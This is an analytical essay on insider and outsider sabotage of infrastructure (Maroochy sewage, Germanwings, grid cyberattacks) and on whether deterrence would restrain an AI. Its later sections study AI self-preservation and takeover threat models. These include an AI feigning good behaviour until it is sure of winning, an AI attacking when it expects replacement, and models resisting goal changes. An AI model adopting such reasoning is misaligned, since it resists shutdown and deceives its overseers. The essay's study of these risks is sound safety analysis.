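Vitek Boden, an Australian engineer, worked for a contractor and supervised the installation of radio-controlled equipment at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire in Queensland. He resigned in December 1999 and then asked the local council for a job, but it turned him down. From February to April 2000 he drove around the district with a laptop, a radio and a stolen controller, sending commands to the pumps. He did so at least 46 times, according to Abrams and Weiss in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*.

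Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. The sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black. The spill was only about 2 percent of the sewage the system handled on an average day.

Boden's authorised access had ended with his job, but he still had an insider's knowledge and equipment, and the system had no defences against hackers. Staff at first blamed installation errors. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Maroochy* (2025) describes how the contractor's investigation gradually ruled out faulty equipment. An engineer recorded the radio traffic and noticed the false commands seemed to come from pumping station 14, which was working normally. He gave the real station a new number, so any further message from "station 14" had to be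 fake. Boden switched to other numbers, but police stopped his car on 23 April and found the equipment inside. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

A pilot can crash a plane without stealing any equipment. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The cockpit door, reinforced to stop hijackers, kept out the captain, who spent the last minutes of the flight trying to break it down.

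French investigators found that Lubitz had a serious mental illness and that a doctor had recommended hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline. He risked losing his licence, and confidentiality rules discouraged the doctors. Once he had locked the cockpit door, nobody else could reach the controls. By contrast, sewage workers can drive out to a pump and restart it, and a reactor can shut down automatically.

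The anthrax letters of 2001 are a less certain case. At least five letters containing anthrax spores went to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax, five of whom died, and the spores contaminated 35 postal facilities. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

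The FBI found the same rare genetic mutations in the anthrax from the letters and in a flask of anthrax that Ivins looked after. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in 2011 and concluded that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Even a perfect match would not have shown who sent the letters, because other researchers had access to the flask. The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial and included the long evenings he spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the letters were sent.

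Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins was probably responsible. They think he wanted to revive interest in anthrax as a threat, which would help his research, and did not really mean to kill anyone. They argue that many more people would have died if he had. This account of his motive is only as strong as the case against him, and the letters are mixed evidence for it. The first ones told the reader to take penicillin, but the later ones told two senators that they would die.

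Whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters had a lethal strain and knew how to prepare it. Aum Shinrikyo had years and a lot of money, but it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless vaccine strain. If the sender was an insider, a job in the right laboratory provided the strain and expertise that Aum lacked.

### Ten mistaken assumptions

Bunn and Sagan drew on cases from armies, banks, casinos and spy agencies as well as nuclear sites, because nuclear operators share reports of accidents but rarely of security failures. In each of their ten lessons, they warn managers against an assumption.

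| Mistaken assumption | An example that Bunn and Sagan give |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen only elsewhere | Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards against advice, and two of them killed her in 1984 |
| Background checks solve the problem | A trusted employee of many years stole 1.5 kg of enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 |
| Someone will act on warning signs | US Army officers ignored a major's open support for suicide bombing before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
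| Insiders don't conspire | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of enriched uranium in 1998 |
| One good safeguard is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal that they tested |
| Culture and grievances don't matter | A Russian institute switched off a radiation detector every Thursday, and all the staff knew |
| Insiders don't know how to get round security | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst spying for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name |
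| Staff follow the security rules | Guards at nuclear sites patrolled without ammunition |
| Only malicious acts matter | A man allegedly put a virus into a nuclear plant's computers to show that it needed better security |
| Good prevention makes emergency planning unnecessary | The emergency plan for Fukushima called a severe accident "practically unthinkable" |

The guide is a collection of failures, so it does not show how often the same safeguards succeeded. Several of its examples are also thefts or assassinations, which take different skills from sabotage. But its lessons fit the cases above well. Nobody checked Wilkinson's background, the guards at Y-12 ignored the alarms, and Boden had the kind of grievance that Bunn and Sagan regard as a leading cause. They cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 percent of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal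 or a dispute.

In the same study, 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand. Spotting saboteurs in advance is still much harder than this figure makes it seem, because they are rare and other workers cause concern too. To illustrate with two invented rates, suppose that one worker in 100,000 is a future saboteur and that 5 percent of the others behave worryingly. Even if 97 percent of saboteurs do so, only about one in 5,000 of the workers who cause concern would be a saboteur. Reporting such behaviour therefore cannot be the main safeguard, but it is worthwhile, because a manager can talk to someone or limit their access without proving anything.

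### Rare intent and the second person

On every airline flight, the pilots could kill everyone aboard, but only a handful of pilots have ever done so deliberately. The success rate, one of the four factors in the product, is close to one for pilots. Crashes like the Germanwings one are rare because hardly any pilot wants to cause one.

Even people who seem to have had a motive mostly left their access unused. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and could go unescorted outside the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned them about a coming holy war, but apparently none of them reported it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, yet Bunn and Sagan report no damage at any of the plants. The two workers from Doel went to Syria to join the Islamic State.

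Access was therefore often easier to get than the sites' managers assumed, and much of the protection came from how few people intended harm. Reactors also had automatic shutdown and thick containment walls, which even a worker next to a reactor would have had to defeat to cause a large release of radioactive material. The airliner had little protection beyond the rarity of harmful intent. That protection depends on who the insiders are, and an AI system with authorised access would be a new kind of insider.

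A two-person rule guards against insider sabotage by forbidding anyone to enter a sensitive area or do a dangerous job without a second authorised person present. Because most people are harmless, the second person is likely to be an obstacle to a saboteur. If one worker in 100,000 would commit sabotage, the chance that two workers picked at random both would is one in ten billion.

The real benefit is smaller because the two people may not be independent. Insiders recruit one another, and about a tenth of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite were conspiracies. Criminals can also force both people to cooperate. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together, so in 2004 thieves took their families hostage and left with £26 million. Adding more people doesn't always help either, as several guards at Y-12 could have raised the alarm but each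 found a reason not to.

The second person must also be able to recognise what is happening and stop it. Doel's operator introduced a "four eyes" rule, requiring two people in strategic areas, only after the sabotage. A colleague at the valve would probably have been enough to prevent it. After the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already did. A flight attendant would take the place of an absent pilot and could at least open the door to let the pilot back in. The regulator relaxed the advice in 2016, and German airlines dropped the practice the following year, arguing that it did not make flying safer and created a new risk because the door opened more often.

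A rule about who may be in a room would not have stopped Boden at Maroochy, because he sent his commands from a car. The equivalent safeguard there would be a control system that carries out a dangerous command only after a second person approves it.

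## What the cases show about how well the levers are guarded

Insiders start with access to a lever, but many of the outsiders in the earlier sections gained access too. Most of them then did far less harm than the equipment could have caused. In the table, "mass harm" means many deaths or the prolonged loss of an essential service to a large population.

| Adversary and lever | Wanted mass harm? | Reached the lever? | What limited the harm |
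|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers, Ukraine's grid | Unclear, more plausible from 2022 | Yes | Manual operation, faulty malware, early detection |
| Russian hackers, Polish heat and power | Unclear | Yes, at the smaller sites | Grid reserves, backups, software that halted the wiper |
| Hackers with Russian links, Saudi plant | Alleged | Yes, the safety controllers | Automatic shutdown, the hackers' own bugs |
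| Suspected Iranian hackers, American water | Probably not | Yes | Manual operation, stored water, small utilities |
| Chinese hackers, American utilities | Perhaps in a war | At a few sites | No attempt |
| US forces, Caracas grid | No | Very probably | Limited aim |
| IRA, London substations | A long blackout, not a massacre | No | Police and MI5 |
| Vulkangruppe, Berlin cables | Denies it | Yes | Temporary line, emergency generators |
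| Al-Qaeda, airliners | Yes | Yes | Passengers on one plane of four |
| Islamic State, Mosul Dam | Not by this means | Yes | No attempt, probably out of self-interest |
| Aum Shinrikyo, no existing lever | Yes | Never tried | Lack of skill in making its own weapons |
| Wilkinson, Koeberg reactors | No | Yes | His timing, fresh fuel |
| Unknown insider, Doel reactor | Unknown | Yes, the turbine | Automatic shutdown, turbine separate from the reactor |
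| Raiders, Pelindaba uranium | Unknown | No | A call for help from the control centre |
| Protesters, Y-12 uranium | No | No, only the outer wall | Their own aims |
| Boden, Maroochy sewage | No | Yes | Small share of the flow, police |
| Lubitz, airliner | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

### Weak barriers and working buffers

Adversaries reached at least some of the equipment in 13 of the 17 cases. This count makes barriers look weaker than they are, because a plot that fails at the first fence or password rarely leaves enough evidence for anyone to write about it.

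Inspections provide a fairer sample. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic cybersecurity requirements, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The agency may have inspected the utilities that worried it most. A scan the same year found thousands of PLCs exposed to the internet, according to CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time*.

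Barriers were also weak at Poland's wind farms, at substations and power cables, on airliners before September 11, and at the outer fences of two uranium stores. We can learn little from these cases about the inner barriers at nuclear sites, such as vaults and containment walls, because no intruder is known to have tested them.

Buffers limited the harm in most of the electricity and water cases. Staff worked by hand, reloaded backups or drew on reserves, and most services continued or soon returned. Hammer describes a similar case in Muleshoe, Texas, where hackers guessed the password to a control screen in January 2024 and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Buffers helped less in Berlin, where the attackers destroyed equipment, and the passengers on the hijacked planes had no buffer.

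Some adversaries never tried to use a lever. China has left its access unused, the Islamic State left the Mosul Dam standing, and the United States shelved its plans against Iraq and Iran. Their inaction is evidence about those adversaries, not about how well the levers were protected.

Of the adversaries in the table, only al-Qaeda, Aum Shinrikyo and Lubitz, the Germanwings pilot, clearly wanted many people to die. Aum never tried to use an existing lever, while al-Qaeda and Lubitz succeeded with airliners. So the table has no clear case of an adversary who wanted mass death, reached a power station, waterworks or chemical plant, and failed because of its buffers. Petro Rabigh comes closest, if the prosecutors are right about what the hackers wanted. Buffers have a good record, but mostly against attackers who may not have wanted a disaster.

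### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose that every serious attempt has the same chance *s* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *s*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher *s* is, the more surprising a long run of failures becomes. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The largest *s* that passes this test is the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate:

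**s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

The bound is about 45 percent after 5 failed attempts, 14 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 100. With no attempts it is 100 percent, so a lever that nobody has attacked could have no protection.

Suppose 2 percent of serious attempts succeed in a strongly guarded world and 50 percent succeed in a weakly guarded one (both figures are invented). An attempt would then fail 98 percent of the time in the first world and 50 percent of the time in the second, so one failure favours strong protection by about 2 to 1. Five failures favour it by about 29 to 1. If nobody has tried, the absence of a catastrophe does not favour either world.

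Someone who initially thought the weakly guarded world was ten times as likely as the strongly guarded one would, after five failures, think the strongly guarded one was about three times as likely. Even so, the upper bound on the success rate after five failures is still 45 percent. Compared with a 2 percent success rate, five failures are strong evidence against a 50 percent rate but much weaker evidence against a 20 percent rate. They favour 2 percent over 20 percent by less than 3 to 1, and a 20 percent success rate would be alarming for a lever that adversaries attacked often.

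Leaving airliners aside, the cases contain few serious attempts, and any count of them depends on guesses about what the attackers wanted. A strict count might include only the IRA's plan for London and Sandworm's attacks on Ukraine in December 2016 and April 2022. Those three failures put the upper bound at 63 percent. A generous count would add the other two Ukrainian blackouts, Petro Rabigh and Poland, and the resulting seven failures would lower the bound to 35 percent.

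There are no known attempts to cause the largest disasters. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

Databases of hacking contain far more entries, but most are not attempts at a catastrophe. A Cato Institute paper on hacking between rival states counts 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only about 15 percent of these were meant to degrade or destroy part of the target's networks or their functions, and most of the rest were espionage or brief disruption. Putting 272 failures into the formula would give an upper bound of about 1 percent, but this would wrongly count thefts of documents as failed attempts at a catastrophe.

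The same mistake would have made airliners look safe. Suppose an analyst in August 2001 had counted 100 earlier hijackings, an invented figure, and noted that none had ended with a plane hitting a city. The formula would have put the success rate of such an attack at no more than 3 percent. But hardly any of those hijackers had wanted to hit a city. When al-Qaeda tried to, three of its four planes hit buildings.

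### What spoils the count

Governments and companies often keep failed attacks secret. CBS News reports that in June 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the centre had dealt with more than 200 cyberattacks on the country's critical infrastructure in a year, about three-quarters of them linked to hostile states. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these, if any, were serious attempts. If serious attempts have failed in secret, the levers are better guarded than the public record suggests.

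A catastrophe is hard to conceal, but people can be wrong about its cause. When hackers stopped the turbine at the smaller Polish heating plant, staff thought a contractor had made a mistake. People can also mistake ordinary faults for attacks. Hindustan Times reports that after outages at American banks and in air travel in November 2026, the director of national intelligence told Congress that maintenance and technical changes were responsible, not a state attack.

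Sandworm carried out all four Ukrainian attacks, so their failures may share a cause, such as the group's own weaknesses. If the four were counted as one, the generous total would fall from seven attempts to four, and the upper bound would rise from 35 to 53 percent. Many utilities also share contractors and default passwords, so the defenders are not independent either.

An average can hide a single weak site. Suppose 99 of 100 chemical plants would stop every attacker and one would stop nobody. If fifty attackers each picked a plant at random, there would be about a 60 percent chance that all of them failed, and the plants would then seem well guarded. An attacker who knew how to find the weak plant would succeed on the first attempt. The hackers who attacked American waterworks searched for exposed controllers in much this way, so for a capable adversary the weakest lever may matter more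 than the average one. Drawing conclusions about chemical plants from failed attacks on substations is also risky, because the two have different barriers and buffers.

If an attack had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks at the historical record will therefore find no such attack, whether the success rate is 2 percent or 50 percent. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. On this reasoning, our survival is no evidence that humanity is well protected against such attacks.

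The effect matters for the indirect attack that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider, in which terrorists trick states into a nuclear war, but it hardly matters for the levers in the table. Even the US embassy's worst estimate of deaths if the Mosul Dam failed, 1.5 million, is about 0.02 percent of the world's population, so almost everyone would have survived to know about it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether survival is uninformative. Some hold that people should consider themselves more likely to live in a world with many observers. More people survive in worlds where such attacks fail, and in a simple model this exactly restores the ordinary calculation, in which survival is evidence that attacks tend to fail. Near misses avoid this dispute because people survive to count them.

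### Why no catastrophic cyberattack has happened

The longest debate about why catastrophes haven't happened concerns hacking, and some of the disagreement is about what counts as war. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means to an end, and that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated hacking as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

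The blackouts in Ukraine and the attacks in Poland fit Rid's category of sabotage well. His argument is much less useful for judging risk, because an explosion at Petro Rabigh would have been a disaster whether or not anyone called it war. CSIS's definition of catastrophe raises a similar problem. War on the Rocks calls CSIS's claim that no cyber catastrophe has occurred debatable because the definition is so strict, but accepts the general point. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, complains that people have argued about how severe cyberattacks could be without any figures for past economic losses.

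Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 111 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, which they grouped into 45 disputes. In Good Authority's *The 10 things you need to know about cyberconflict* (2015), they report that 73 percent were mere nuisances or disruptions. They argue that rivals tolerate hacking as long as it does not lead directly to deaths, and that attackers mostly stay below that line. They also found six cases of cyberterrorism, all trivial. They expected attacks to become more frequent but to do little harm.

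The Cato Institute's later figures suggest that states have little to gain from hacking one another. Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and each of those also involved other pressure such as sanctions or military threats. A state that cannot win concessions by hacking has less reason to try a catastrophic attack.

The figures' implications for deterrence are less clear. Only about a third of the operations drew a hacking response within a year, and most of those responses were mild. Small Wars Journal (2026) also finds that cyberattacks did not lead to escalation in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. So fear of retaliation is a weak explanation for restraint in small attacks, though it may still prevent much larger ones.

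The data also leave out many of the adversaries that matter here. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Valeriano and Maness's book, the reviewer Lindsay criticised it for covering only incidents between rival states, and noted that it shows restraint only in incidents that became public. Rival states have governments, territory and trade to lose, so one would expect them to show restraint.

China's unused access fits Valeriano and Maness's theory well, and the attacks on American water systems mostly fit it too. Later events in 2026 fit it less well, because the fires in French supermarkets and rising temperatures in blood stores could easily have killed someone, even if the hackers did not intend it.

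Schneier thinks nothing like September 11 has happened since because terrorists are rare, and he doubts that police and intelligence work explains it. He still expects a terrorist cyberattack "sooner or later". He quotes Graham, who says that anyone who wants a major blackout would do better to bomb power lines and distribution centres than to hack them.

The evidence for Graham's point is good. The IRA chose explosives, a fire in Berlin did more harm than the best-known grid hack, and Russia has caused much larger blackouts in Ukraine with missiles than with malware. On 3 November 2026 Russian strikes hit energy facilities in ten Ukrainian regions and forced emergency power cuts, according to UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026).

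But this explains only why attackers rarely use hacking, not why so few people bomb substations, which have little protection against bombs. Graham's argument therefore still depends on Schneier's claim that few people want to. That claim is only partly reassuring, because al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks with just 19 hijackers.

**Martin's equilibrium.** Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, combines several explanations in Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*. He thinks that three conditions have kept hacking harmful but not catastrophic:

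- *People rarely leave human safety entirely to computers.* When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled flights on a huge scale, but every plane already in the air landed safely. Crews and controllers used backup communications and manual flying. Trains, similarly, should stop if their signals fail.
- *Few actors can carry out the most destructive attacks.* These take years of preparation, skilled people, hidden infrastructure and some luck. The states that can do it also weigh the consequences first, as China does with the United States.
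- *Defenders can use the same tools as attackers.* Both sides scan the internet for unprotected systems, for example, and attackers have never gained an overall advantage.

Martin makes an exception for hospitals, where people are already ill and depend on working equipment. He cites a University of Minnesota study which estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Such deaths are hard to attribute with certainty, but the estimate casts doubt on CSIS's 2020 statement that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack.

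Martin's argument about safety is essentially about buffers, and the electricity and water cases support it. Petro Rabigh is a harder test because the hackers attacked the safety computers themselves. No staff watched the French refrigerators at night, so safety there did depend on the equipment.

Martin's point about capable actors combines two explanations, difficulty and calculation, which different cases support. Sandworm's errors and its long preparation in Ukraine show how difficult these attacks are even for a state with few inhibitions. China's behaviour is better evidence of calculation. GovAI's analysis also supports the claim about difficulty. It examined two ways to cause a very large blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, and starting and sustaining a chain of failures across the grid. It did not find a single technical bottleneck, and concluded that the main constraint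 seems to be the attackers' operational capacity. Martin considers this condition the most likely to weaken, partly because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier.

The evidence on defenders' tools is mixed. Ukrainian defenders found the April 2022 malware before it cut the power, and security software halted the wiper at Poland's large heating plant. But many American water utilities remained exposed after years of public warnings, and a tool that finds an open controller helps defenders only if someone then secures it.

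In a guest essay for the Center for AI Safety on the "cyberattack overhang", software entrepreneur Steve Newman attributes the calm mainly to attackers' reluctance, because he thinks the systems themselves are weak. He mentions that in 2017 anyone could open a sensitive application at Equifax, a credit reporting company, by typing "admin" as both user name and password.

China's access to American utilities is the best case for Newman's view. The American plans against Iraq and Iran also support it. Iran's own conduct supports it to some extent, because Iran had probably not attacked American water systems on this scale until it was at war.

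Ukraine is the best case against the idea that adversaries rarely use these levers because they choose to hold back, although Russia may have held back at first. The Cato Institute points to Russia's "evident cyber restraint" during the 2022 invasion, when it used hacking mostly to disrupt and spy. GZERO Media's *Why hasn’t Ukraine suffered a debilitating Russian cyberattack?* notes that Sandworm was in a Ukrainian power company's network in February 2022 but did not try to cut the power until April. This would make sense if Moscow expected to win quickly and wanted the infrastructure intact.

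The National Interest's *Why Russia's Cyber Warriors Haven't Crippled Ukraine* adds that Russian troops relied on Ukraine's civilian telephone networks, and that the NotPetya malware of 2017 had also done damage inside Russia. These are good reasons for restraint in the first weeks of the war, but they explain much less after Russia began firing missiles at power stations in October 2022.

Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020) objected to CSIS's scepticism, warning against using what had happened in peacetime to predict the role of cyberattacks in future wars. Since then, Russia has fought Ukraine for years and Iran has fought the United States, and hackers attacked infrastructure in both wars without causing a catastrophe. This answers part of the objection, but a war between the United States and China could still be different because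 China has had years to prepare.

Newman's inference also omits buffers. Weak passwords show that barriers are weak, but a system with weak barriers can still fail safely. In one of his own examples, Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling system collapsed after a blizzard in December 2022, and the airline cancelled more than 15,000 flights. The failure stranded passengers but did not bring down any planes, as Martin would expect.

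Newman and Martin can both be right about the same system, because Newman is mostly concerned with whether infrastructure keeps working, while Martin asks whether people die when it stops. Less restrained attackers could probably cause many more outages than have been recorded, because many barriers are weak. To kill large numbers of people, they would usually have to defeat the buffers as well, and hardly anyone is known to have tried.

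## Whether deterrence and self-interest would restrain an AI

China has not used its access to American utilities to disrupt them, perhaps because it fears retaliation. The Islamic State did not destroy the Mosul Dam, probably because the flood would have hit a city it ruled and taxed. A misaligned AI has no country to retaliate against and no tax revenue to lose, so it might have no reason to hold back.

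Self-interest is more likely than fear of punishment to restrain an AI. An AI with almost any goal has something to lose, because it cannot pursue the goal after being switched off. But this restrains the AI only if it expects people to leave it running when it behaves, and AI companies routinely replace their models.

### What a threat needs in order to work

A threat deters an adversary only under four conditions:

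- The adversary values something that the threat would take away.
- The defender can identify who attacked.
- The adversary believes that the defender will carry out the threat after an attack, and will not do so otherwise.
- The adversary takes the threat into account when it decides what to do.

Each condition for deterrence has failed with human adversaries. Lubitz, the Germanwings pilot, was ready to die, so no threat of punishment could have stopped him. Iran could expect doubts about who had locked American water utilities out of their controllers. President Biden threatened Russia over ransomware gangs and never followed through. If mid-ranking Iranian officers attacked the utilities on their own initiative, as one analyst suspects, threats against Iran's leaders were aimed at the wrong people.

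An AI has no body to imprison and no family to protect. It also has no constituency like the IRA's supporters, whom a massacre would have put off. But it may have a goal and the means to pursue it, such as computing power and time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyzes conflict between humans and AIs based on how AIs behave, not on whether they are conscious. In this sense, an AI that reliably acts to stay switched on "values" staying on, so a threat of shutdown can influence it.

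An AI could be harder or easier to identify than a human hacker. Investigators needed more than a year to link the malware at Petro Rabigh to a Russian institute. An AI that broke into a waterworks from rented servers might leave much the same traces as a person, and investigators might blame a foreign government. An AI running on its developer's own computers is easier to catch because the company can record its actions there, provided the AI cannot alter the records.

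Punishment is more complicated for an AI because it can run as thousands of copies at once, and shutting down the copy that attacked leaves the others running. If some have spread to computers that nobody knows about, there may be no way to reach them all. But punishment can be unusually thorough for copies that the developer controls. A company can withdraw a model everywhere after one copy misbehaves, whereas no government can arrest every hacker in a hostile country because one of them attacked a substation. If the copies share a goal, each has a reason not to provoke a withdrawal.

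The threat of shutdown is easy to believe. Salib and Goldstein point out that under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or alter it at will, and the authorities would take the company's side if the AI resisted. The company also has a motive, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent.

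The harder part of deterring an AI is convincing it that people won't shut it down if it behaves. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would not deter a misaligned AI, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing worse to fear. Economists make the same point about capital punishment, since someone who already faces execution cannot be punished more severely for another crime.

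A simple comparison shows how much depends on that promise. Suppose that an AI wants only to keep running. If it behaves, people leave it running with probability *q*. If it attacks, it wins and keeps running with probability *s*, and otherwise they shut it down. It gains by attacking if

**s > q**

An AI that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of staying on if it behaves (*q*) would gain from an attack only if the attack's chance of success (*s*) were higher than that. An AI that expects to be replaced and puts *q* at 5 percent would gain from an attack with a 10 percent chance of success. Harsher penalties change neither probability. Good barriers and buffers lower *s*, and a believable promise to leave the AI running raises *q*.

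Finally, deterrence works only if the AI takes the threat of reprisal into account when it decides what to do. A system that calculates carefully might do so more consistently than an angry or frightened person. But an AI that considers only its current task may ignore a reprisal that would come after the task ends.

### Self-preservation as a source of restraint

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself. Even a chess program that doesn't value survival for its own sake cannot win games after someone turns it off. Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If they are right, shutdown is a real threat to most misaligned AIs, which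 would resemble China more than Lubitz in this respect.

The threat of shutdown would not deter every AI. Bostrom noted that software that can copy itself need not value any particular copy much, since another can pursue the same goal. An AI may also have a goal that it can finish. If it wanted only to black out one city, being shut down the next day would not matter to it.

Some experimental evidence supports the general claim. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals, though researchers had designed those tests to look for such behaviour.

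Self-preservation can also be a motive for attack, since people are the ones who might switch the AI off. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how powerful the AI is. Salib and Goldstein distinguish three levels:

| Power of the AI | Position towards humans | Effect of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Humans can reliably control it | Hardly needed |
| Moderate | It might win a conflict but could lose | May restrain it |
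| High | It could reliably overpower humanity | Little or none |

A limited attack is a bad choice for an AI of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that kills one chief executive to avoid shutdown, and expect it to face "reprisal from a broader coalition of humans". A blackout in one city would have a similar effect, because it would show that the AI was dangerous but leave almost everyone who could shut it down unharmed. It might also cut off electricity that the AI needs. So using most of the levers in the earlier cases one at a time would be a poor strategy for an AI that wants to survive.

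Salib and Goldstein argue that because a limited attack provokes a counterattack, each side has a reason to disable the other permanently or not attack at all. Fear of reprisal may therefore prevent isolated attacks on power stations without ruling out a plan to use many levers at once. An AI that reasoned this way would behave well until it was confident of winning, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about its aims.

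How long an AI would wait to attack depends on how long it expects to last. In the earlier comparison between using hidden access now and saving it for a war, once a later opportunity became unlikely, only the threat of retaliation prevented an attack. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is unlikely to get a later opportunity. It also has little to fear from retaliation, since it will lose everything anyway, so it would attack now.

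Imminent replacement could remove two of an AI's reasons for restraint. The AI might still wait if it expected its successor to share its goals, because the successor could act on its behalf.

### A proposal to give AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose to change these incentives by giving AIs some of the legal rights that companies have. They start with a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

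| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

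One possible remedy is a legal right for AIs not to be deleted. In the model, humans would still exploit the AIs but treat them less badly, in effect giving up part of the 5,000 they get from a one-sided attack. The AIs must receive more than 1,000 or they would rather fight, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would rather leave the AIs alone. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions, but no transfer would if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999. Humans could also take the right back later, and the AIs would know that.

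Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the courts might not survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. An AI in this position would have property, income and trading partners to lose.

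Evidence about people makes it plausible that trade encourages restraint. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had many other reasons to want peace, and an AI might have none of those.

The model also makes peace look more secure than it would be. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade gains a player 3 and has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, and willingness to keep trading can't raise it to the 5,000 needed for peace. The chance of ending would have to be below 0.06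 percent per trade. An AI that expected to be replaced would have the same reason to discount later trades.

Attacking can still be rational even when trade is possible. An AI that expects humans to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome, so trade requires each side to trust the other not to strike first.

The main objection is that humans may eventually have nothing that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail, but they think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time, even if AIs were better at every task. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still saves $200 by hiring Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500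 in lost fees.

This answers only part of the objection. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than seizing their land, power stations and computers. Alice cannot take over Betty's office, but a powerful AI might be able to seize these assets. The proposal is therefore most promising for AIs of moderate power, which need human cooperation and cannot be sure of winning a fight.

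### Skill and the wish to destroy

Restraint may explain only part of why humans have rarely carried out destructive attacks. The security researcher Rob Graham suggested that violent people and technical people may barely overlap. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes this pattern in hacking, where terrorists seek disruption or destruction but have historically had little technical ability, while states have some of the most advanced tools and respond to diplomatic pressure to varying degrees. Aum Shinrikyo also had the motive but not the skill in its biological programme.

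Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that new technologies could put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that knowledge alone might be enough to build some later weapons. AI could supply that knowledge to people who already have the motive. The Center for AI Safety warns that AI may soon let non-state groups that answer to nobody carry out large and sophisticated attacks.

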